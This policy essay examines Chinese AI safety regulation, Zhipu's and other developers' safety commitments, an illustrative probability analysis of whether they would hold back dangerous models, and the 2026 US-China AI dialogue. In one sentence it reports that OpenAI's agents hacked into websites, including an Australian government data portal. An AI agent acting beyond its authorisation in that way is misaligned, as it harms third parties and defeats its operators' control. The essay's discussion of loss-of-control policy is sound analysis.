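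TC260 published the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that its progress might exceed human foresight and control. A page later, it says that development and safety deserve equal weight, then calls promoting innovation the first priority. Either side of the race dispute could cite these passages for support.

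The committee also defines safety broadly. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) notes that the third edition of the framework covers threats to ideological security and even supply disruptions caused by foreign export controls. It also explains that the framework can eventually affect companies by feeding into national standards, then into rules for each industry, and then into the way companies grade their own risks. The Carnegie Endowment similarly described the 2025 edition as non-binding but a possible preview of standards and regulation.

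Binding law has moved more slowly. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in late 2025, but it created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Officials have gone further on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the national planning commission and the industry ministry identified "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The policy's legal force is unclear. The Straits Times' version of the Reuters report refers to guidelines, while The Standard's version, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), refers to rules.

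A mandatory national standard on agent safety is also being drafted. It may be modest, since a TC260 report on threats from agents dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures. However, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) interprets the report's proposals to constrain agents' autonomy as reflecting some concern about loss of human control.

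A draft export rule comes closest to setting a capability threshold. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed restricting foreign transfers of the core technology behind certain large models. The rule would cover models trained on "important data" that either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The restrictions are still a draft, but companies already have to register the exports concerned, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

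This threshold determines who may obtain a model abroad, unlike a Seoul threshold, which determines whether the developer may release it at all. The ministry would also exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and streamline other open-source exports, for example through automatic licences. A dangerous model whose weights anyone could download might therefore face fewer obstacles than a safer one licensed to a single foreign bank.

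| Measure | Is it binding? | What does it cover? | Does it make a developer withhold a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) and later test requirements | Yes | Mainly content | Only if the service fails the content tests |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Loss of control, among many other risks | No |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Yes, but the AI clause adds no requirements | AI development and safety in general | No |
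| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Unclear | Operational loss of control, data poisoning | No such duty reported |
| National standard on agent safety | It will be, but is still a draft | Agent safety | Not yet known |
| Export rules (October 2026) | Only the interim registration duty | Transfers of advanced technology abroad | No |

Beijing could probably do more to make AI companies follow published safety policies. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post, argues that the government already has the tools to do this and that using them would serve its own stated goals. If so, the lack of Chinese safety frameworks reflects the state's choices as well as the companies'.

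A broader law may be coming. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, said the commission was speeding up legislation to cover AI models throughout their life cycle. He also said that developers should disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. A legal duty to disclose could help outsiders more than Commitment V, which lets each company decide how much to disclose. Wang promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies, so any effect may take time.

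### From industry pledge to regulation

If the Chinese Commitments became law, it would matter less whether the signatories had meant them. AIIA's recommendations and self-discipline pledge of 2019 and 2020 are a precedent. Singer sees them as the foundation for the later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The algorithm rules came into force in March 2022 and the deepfake rules in January 2023, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by a Chinese law firm. The algorithm rules require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations and forbid them from using algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. The deepfake rules require companies to file their algorithms if a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a criterion the CAC later used in the generative AI measures. Companies therefore had duties that a regulator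 could enforce within about two to four years of an unenforceable pledge.

The pledge came before the rules, but its influence on them is less clear. Singer does not trace particular clauses from the pledge into the rules, and the CAC might have written much the same rules without it. AIIA also works under the industry ministry, which is separate from the CAC. If related rules follow the Chinese Commitments after the same interval as the earlier pledge, they would appear between late 2026 and late 2028, so it is too early to say that the Commitments have failed to lead to rules.

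There are some signs that state rules are following the companies' commitments. In Commitment VI the companies promised to study agents for uncontrollable elements, and 17 months later the CAC and two other government bodies issued their policy on loss of control over agents. The policy also covers data poisoning, which the companies had promised in Commitment III to detect. CAICT could have carried ideas from one text to the other. It plays a central role in both national AI standards and the corporate commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

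But a simpler explanation is that open-source agents spread rapidly in China from late 2025 (Zhao, 2026, *China's new AI rules*), and officials would probably have responded to them anyway. Companies also don't need a pledge to influence regulation, as Alibaba and DeepSeek showed when they helped to draft the content tests. The agent policy is consistent with Singer's pattern but does not confirm it.

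State rules may also have influenced the commitments. The generative AI measures were already in force when the 17 companies signed in December 2024, so some of the testing the companies promised overlapped with what the law required of their public chatbots. An outsider who sees a signatory testing its chatbot for harmful answers cannot tell whether the commitments made any difference.

Even if the Chinese Commitments became law word for word, they would not create a legal duty to stop. Officials would have to add one, perhaps by including severe risks in the tests a service must pass before launch. They have already set numerical pass marks for content, so they are evidently willing to set thresholds when they care about the result.

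### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together people who might want such a threshold. It launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network on AI development and safety, with development listed first. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT.

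Several of the people behind it have warned publicly about catastrophic risks. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor, advises China's State Council and co-wrote a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. They are better placed than foreign critics to persuade Chinese officials.

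The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institution under the industry ministry. It supports the semiconductor industry association and does work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or may be there to represent the interests of development against those of safety.

They found that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions. It did not test models itself, but some of its members did, including testing whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Its leaders credibly claimed to have government support, but the exact relationship was unclear. In June 2025 the association had no formal secretariat, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

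The association lacked dedicated staff and a dedicated budget in 2025, and it is unconfirmed whether it has gained them since. In 2026 the more consequential work seems to have taken place in the standards system. TC260's working group on AI held its first meeting on 31 March. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, called there for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). When The Straits Times described China's preparations for loss of control that September, it covered the CAC's frameworks and the agent guidelines but did not mention the association.

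Mutual recognition is only a proposal so far, but it could help an American developer more than a general promise of cooperation, because both sides would have to agree on what counts as an adequate test. The association gives Chinese experts a way to discuss such proposals abroad, but it has no known power to make Zhipu or Moonshot do anything.

### What state involvement does to a promise

Optimists think a Chinese company's promise has more force than a Western pledge because a ministry backs it, while pessimists think the promise counts only as long as it suits the Party.

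The delayed chatbots of 2023 and the campaign against non-compliant products give the optimistic view some support. Companies comply with Chinese regulators even when it hurts their business, and no American official has comparable power over a White House pledge. But the ministry backs the Chinese Commitments, while the promise to stop is in the Seoul text, which no Chinese ministry is known to back. Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline for its framework, and there is no sign that any Chinese official objected.

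The best evidence for the pessimistic view is how policy has changed with China's position. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing promotes technology for growth when it feels behind and tightens ideological control when it feels strong. In 2023, for example, regulators softened their draft of the generative AI measures before issuing the final version, which called for equal emphasis on development and safety.

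If that pattern holds, the race argument may be wrong about timing. Chinese developers would face the loosest rules while they are behind and tighter ones once they catch up. Anthropic's plan for a long American lead would then prolong the period when Beijing has the most reason to put growth first. But the control that Singer and Sheehan describe is ideological, and a government can censor chatbots strictly while ignoring biological risks. They also warn that Beijing has become harder to predict, since DeepSeek's success raised its confidence in Chinese AI while the wider economy remained weak.

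The Party's priorities could also shift towards severe risks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". That is only a statement of principle, but Chinese officials have more reason to act on it than on a company's pledge.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index offers a rough test of both views. The institute said the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect the regulatory environment, and its reviewers criticised the companies as passive. If the ministry's backing had given the commitments much extra force, the companies should have been doing noticeably more than the law required. The remarks suggest they were not, which favours the pessimistic view. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after that year's World AI Conference, finding that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of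 compliance rather than a research priority of their own.

A company that waits for instructions will not restrain itself first, but it may stop quickly if the government tells it to. Beijing's intentions therefore matter more to the race argument than the companies' do. An American government that wanted Chinese restraint would do better to negotiate with Chinese officials than to seek more voluntary commitments from companies.

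Regulation alone cannot explain what companies disclose, because companies under the same rules behave differently. In September 2026 a column in Jewish World Review cited Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. If the law required such reports, all ten should have published them. The five that did must have had some other reason, such as customers, competition or the commitments, but the count alone cannot show which.

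Zhipu's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks is the clearest case of a Chinese developer apparently doing more than the rules required. The model was nearly as good at hacking as American ones, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. No known Chinese rule required the delay, and the export registration duty did not yet exist. Officials may have asked for the delay privately, and it did Zhipu little harm, but the decision suggests that the company does not act only on orders.

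## Weighing the commitments and naming the evidence that would settle the dispute

Zhipu signed the commitments at Seoul, missed the deadline for its framework and later held back a model's weights for up to two weeks. Advocates on either side can pick whichever of these facts suits them. A fairer method is to ask how much more likely each fact is from a developer that would hold back a model despite noticeable harm to its business than from one that would not. Losing customers to a rival that released first would be one such harm.

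### How far a signature and a framework move the estimate

Nobody has measured these likelihoods, so all the probabilities used here are illustrative, and readers who dislike them can substitute their own.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 20% are willing to hold back a model at a significant loss to themselves, and the rest are not. Of the willing developers, 90% sign a set of safety commitments. So do 70% of the unwilling ones, because signing pleases governments and customers and requires very little. Long after the deadline, 30% of the willing signatories still have no framework, perhaps because they are short of staff or nervous about disclosure. Among the unwilling signatories, 80% have none.

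| Illustrative figures | Willing developers | Unwilling developers | Share that is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Signed | 180 | 560 | 24% |
| Signed, no framework long after the deadline | 54 | 448 | 11% |
| Signed and published a framework | 126 | 112 | 53% |

A developer's signature raises the estimate by only four percentage points, because most of the unwilling developers sign too. If the developer has no framework, the estimate falls to about 11%, below the starting point. A published framework would have raised it to about 53%.

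The starting figure of 20% is the easiest to dispute, but the direction of the result does not depend on it. With these figures, the signature and the missing framework together roughly halve the odds that a developer is willing, so a starting figure of 50% would fall to about 33%, and one of 5% to about 2.5%.

The result depends more on why willing developers fail to publish. No Chinese official is known to have pressed Zhipu for a framework, and several Western signatories were late as well. If 60% rather than 30% of willing signatories would behave as Zhipu did, the missing framework would lower the estimate only from 24% to 19%.

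The example also leaves DeepSeek at 24% while Zhipu falls to 11%, because DeepSeek signed the Chinese Commitments, which require no framework. A company should not look less trustworthy merely because it promised more. The mistake is to give every signature the same weight. Few Chinese companies accepted the Seoul text, which includes a promise to stop, so signing it should count as stronger evidence of willingness. If 30% of willing Chinese developers and 10% of unwilling ones would sign such a text, Zhipu's signature would raise the estimate from 20% to about 43%, and its failure to provide the promised framework would lower it to about 22%, close to where it started.

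### Why costly signals count for more

A costly signal is an act that a developer with no intention of restraint would have to give up a lot to imitate. The sacrifice matters because developers who do intend restraint are more willing to make it.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 5 units to any developer, in contracts and official goodwill, and signing a commitment means giving up 1. Every developer gains by signing, so a signature doesn't show which developers are willing to keep the commitment. Suppose also that delaying a flagship model for six months means giving up 8. An unwilling developer would lose 3 overall by delaying for the sake of its reputation. A willing developer also cares about the harm the model might do, and if it values avoiding that harm at 5, it gains 2 overall, so only the willing developer delays.

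In practice, some willing developers would never have reason to delay, and an unwilling one might do so by mistake or under orders. Suppose 40% of willing developers and 2% of unwilling ones would at some point hold back a finished flagship model for six months on safety grounds. Seeing Zhipu do so would raise the estimated probability that it is willing from 11% to about 71%. The increase is large because willing developers would be 20 times as likely as unwilling ones to delay, even though fewer than half of them ever would.

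Zhipu's delay of up to two weeks for GLM-5.3 was a much smaller sacrifice. An unwilling developer might accept such a delay to avoid bad publicity, or because its engineers needed the time anyway. If 60% of willing developers and 40% of unwilling ones would have delayed the release, the delay raises the estimate only slightly, from 11% to about 15%.

As evidence, a framework falls somewhere between a signature and a long delay. Writing one takes a few people some months, and the larger burden comes only if the company's own model later reaches a threshold the framework names. A company can avoid that burden by writing vaguely. If 70% of willing signatories and half of unwilling ones would publish a vague framework, publication would raise the estimate that a signatory is willing from 24% to only about 31%. A framework from Zhipu would therefore justify the larger increase only if testers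 could use it to tell when a GLM model had crossed a threshold.

A company may also keep its model's weights private for profit rather than caution, since it can then sell access to the model. GLM-5.5 is late because Zhipu lacks computing power, but someone who knew only about the delay might have attributed it to safety. A delay is evidence of caution only when the company has a finished product, a commercial reason to release it and a stated problem that outsiders can examine.

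### When restraint pays

To decide whether to hold back, an American developer needs to know what it stands to gain or lose, even if it has an accurate estimate of Zhipu's intentions. Gains and losses here are measured against a world in which both sides race. If both hold back, the American side gains G, for example because both have more time to make their models safe. If only the American side holds back, it loses L because the Chinese side pulls ahead.

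Let *p* be the probability that the Chinese side reciprocates. The expected result of restraint is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With G = 3 and L = 1, restraint is worthwhile if the probability of reciprocation is above 25%, but that threshold rises to 75% with G = 1 and L = 3.

Of the illustrative estimates, 11% is too low for restraint to pay at either threshold. Restraint would pay at 11% only if G were more than eight times L. The estimate for a bare signature, 24%, is just below the lower threshold, but the difference is too small to base a decision on. At 53%, the estimate for a signatory that has published a framework, restraint pays when G = 3 and L = 1 but not when G = 1 and L = 3.

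Much of the dispute over China is therefore about G and L, even when people argue about trust. Someone who thinks, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead of a few months could bring permanent dominance assigns a very large L, and no plausible framework from Zhipu would raise *p* above the threshold. Someone who thinks that nobody could control the winning system assigns a large G and a small L, and may favour restraint even on weak evidence about China. A long American lead also makes L small. The commitments can change a decision only for people between these positions.

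The 11% estimate is also for a slightly different probability than *p*. It is the chance that a developer would hold back at real sacrifice, whatever its rivals did, while *p* is the chance that it would hold back if American developers did. *p* could well be higher than 11%, because a developer willing to stop alone would probably also stop if its rivals did, and some developers unwilling to stop alone might do so if their rivals stopped first. But neither set of commitments covers what signatories would do in that situation, so the signatures are little evidence of how much higher *p* might be.

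Even a sincere Zhipu might not persuade American developers to wait, because the Seoul promise to stop applies whether or not competitors stop. If Zhipu were certain to keep it, a selfish American developer would be choosing between mutual restraint and racing ahead of a rival that had already stopped, and might prefer to race. Its motive would then be the prize for winning, and premise 3 would play no part in its decision. A Chinese promise to stop *if American developers stop* would give such a developer a better reason to wait.

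### Why one signatory is not enough

So far the calculation treats China as one developer. If several Chinese developers could take the lead, American restraint is reciprocated only if all of them hold back too.

Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are reasonable candidates. Suppose, generously, that all four had signed at Seoul and published good frameworks, so that each had a 53% chance of holding back. If they decided independently, the chance that all four would hold back is 0.53⁴, or about 8%. Each would need about a 71% chance of holding back for the group to reach the 25% threshold, and about a 93% chance for it to reach the 75% threshold.

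The four developers would not decide independently, though, because one government regulates them all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Beijing orders all four to stop, and that otherwise each has a 53% chance of stopping on its own. The chance that all four stop then rises from 8% to about 26%. If there were no frameworks and each developer had only an 11% chance of stopping on its own, the total would still be about 20%. In this example, a modest chance of a state order raises the odds that all four stop by more than four good frameworks do.

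The number of developers that matter can also fall. If chip shortages left only one Chinese laboratory near the frontier, an American developer would need to know little about China beyond that laboratory's intentions, though the developer might still keep racing because of its American rivals.

### What the calculation leaves out

Many safety measures give up nothing to a rival. An American developer that protects its weights from theft is defending its lead, not showing restraint, so L is zero or negative for that measure. The same is roughly true of tests that run while engineers finish other work. Someone who accepts every premise of the race argument can still support these measures, whatever Zhipu does. The threshold matters for choices that would set a developer back, such as withholding a finished model or stopping a training run.

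Restraint can also be conditional. An American developer might pause for a year but announce that it will resume if a Chinese competitor deploys a model above an agreed level of danger. Suppose a year of one-sided restraint would bring a loss of L = 3 and mutual restraint a gain of G = 1. If the American developer noticed such a deployment within a month and resumed at once, and the loss grew evenly over the year, L would fall to 0.25 and the threshold would fall from 75% to 20%.

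The American developer can limit its loss only if it notices the other company's dangerous step in time. Anyone can see that a company has published weights or opened a service, so a condition about deployment is fairly easy to check. A condition about training is much harder to check, because a company can train a model for months without telling anyone. If the dangerous step is internal, such as using a model to speed up the company's own research, the American developer might learn of it only after most of the loss had occurred.

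The two sides could start with a delay shorter than a year. If American developers held back one model for a month and asked Chinese developers to do the same, they would risk little and get the first direct evidence on reciprocity, which signed commitments cannot provide. A test this small would not show what either side would do when the stakes were higher.

### Observations that would move the estimate

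Elmgren and colleagues called compliance by Chinese developers a key indicator of concern about safety in China. Some kinds of compliance are more informative than others, and it would help if both sides said in advance what they expected to see.

| Observation | Expected if Chinese developers would restrain themselves | Expected if they would not | Closest known case by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
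| A Zhipu framework with thresholds | Thresholds that a tester could apply to a GLM model, kept when a model comes close to them | No framework, or one too vague for any model to fail | None by Zhipu's own account in spring 2026; later months unconfirmed |
| A release delayed, or weights withheld, on safety grounds | The delay lasts until the company has fixed a stated problem, even if rivals release first | The delay is short, or suits the company commercially | GLM-5.3 weights held back for up to two weeks; a similar condition on GLM-5.4 |
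| Outside testing before release, with published results | Testers choose the tests and publish bad results as well as good ones | Testing stays in-house, or happens after release | A British government test of Kimi K3, apparently after its release |
| Incident reports | The company reports serious failures before outsiders discover them | Outsiders or leaks reveal them first | Unconfirmed; Chinese officials are preparing legislation that may require disclosure |
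| Conduct when state priorities shift | Testing and delays continue when Beijing presses for growth | Safety work shrinks when officials lose interest | No clear case known |
| An offer to stop if American developers stop | Named companies offer terms that others could check | Companies support restraint only in general words | Zhipu's chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, with no terms for his own company |

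The two delays in releasing weights are the most favourable evidence so far, and they count against the claim that Chinese developers have never shown any caution. But they are too short to refute premise 3, because its defenders can accept that Zhipu will wait a fortnight and still deny that it would wait six months.

GLM-5.5 could provide a better test. If Zhipu gets the chips it needs, it will by then have gone months without a new flagship, and its shareholders will want one. If its testers then find that the model helps novices make a biological weapon, another long delay would be very expensive, and Zhipu could no longer blame the chip shortage. A published account of the test and the delay would be the strongest evidence yet against premise 3. If Zhipu published the weights despite that finding, advocates of restraint should stop citing its Seoul promise.

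If GLM-5.5 passed its tests and came out on time, the dispute would remain unsettled, because a developer would release a safe model whether or not it would honor a promise to stop. That promise is tested only when a company has a dangerous model to give up, so the dispute could stay open for years even if every Chinese signatory kept its commitments.

Outside testing would help because it takes some decisions away from the company. A developer risks little when it pays for a test, chooses the questions and may suppress the results, and much more when the testers can publish a failure a week before launch. A Chinese company may find it hard to accept foreign government testers, but Shanghai AI Lab could do the work if it were equally free to publish. A buyer in Washington would trust its results less than those of British testers, though more than Zhipu's own.

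A company that reports its incidents can look worse than one that stays silent, so an outsider can learn very little from a count of zero. In 2026, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If Zhipu or DeepSeek volunteered something equally embarrassing, the report should count partly in the company's favour, even though critics might treat it as proof of carelessness, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have kept quiet.

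A change in state priorities would help separate Zhipu's intentions from the government's. If Beijing relaxed its rules to speed up growth and Zhipu kept delaying risky models, the restraint would be Zhipu's own. If Beijing instead tightened its rules and every laboratory stopped, an American developer could count on them to hold back for as long as the policy lasted. One sign of such a policy would be a domestic role for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which so far mainly represents China abroad. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that a domestic role would be stronger evidence that China's leaders were concerned about frontier risks.

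### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Governments could supply some of this evidence, and the American and Chinese governments have had a forum for doing so since September 2026. By late November, the forum had produced no known way to verify what any developer does.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China and the United States held a first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade consultations. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), published before Xi Jinping's state visit, reported that Washington wanted a way for each country to alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

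During the visit, the two governments agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). That name suggests an agreement closer to the subject of the Seoul Commitments than this one is. As announced, neither the channel nor the dialogue commits a developer to test, delay or stop anything.

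If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could use an incident channel to ask quickly whether somebody had ordered the attack. But each government would learn only what the other chose to report, and only after something had gone wrong. An American developer that had paused could not use the channel to find out whether Zhipu had paused too.

Even the channel needs work before it can operate. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described the steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first need domestic rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings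 Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

The domestic reporting rules could matter more to the race argument than the hotline. If Beijing required Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot to report dangerous failures, it would know more about whether they kept their promises, and it could share some of that information if it were willing. Triolo thought that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information, which gives both a reason to share as little as possible.

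Early in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Such an exchange would come closer to verification, because nobody can check whether a model has crossed a threshold without some agreement on how to test it. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that officials had held technical talks and had nothing to announce. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* quotes him as saying of the two countries' views, "They've heard ours, but that's still a work in progress."

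Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding is important, but it covers only armed forces, so a Chinese developer could follow it and still release a model that helped novices make weapons.

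It is also a poor precedent for verification, because an unwritten promise is harder to check than either set of company commitments. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the summit included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still had to decide which operations counted as major.

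Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report relayed in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But in Shenzhen he also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. That description could easily include shared tests and inspections.

Bessent, who leads the American side, continued to defend the race, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Talks and competition can go on together, as they did over nuclear weapons, but a Chinese developer asked to reveal its test results would reasonably wonder whether American officials would use them to decide what to restrict next.

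Some specialists doubt the talks can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. He said that cooperation is complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, but that talking might still build some confidence. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

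Officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion column published by the Chinese outlet Caixin three days before the planned round, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such an agreement would give outsiders a standard for judging Zhipu even if the company never published its own framework, and it could cover DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have made no promise to stop. To affect the threshold for restraint, the agreement would also have to let each side find out within weeks whether the other side's developers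 had met the standard.
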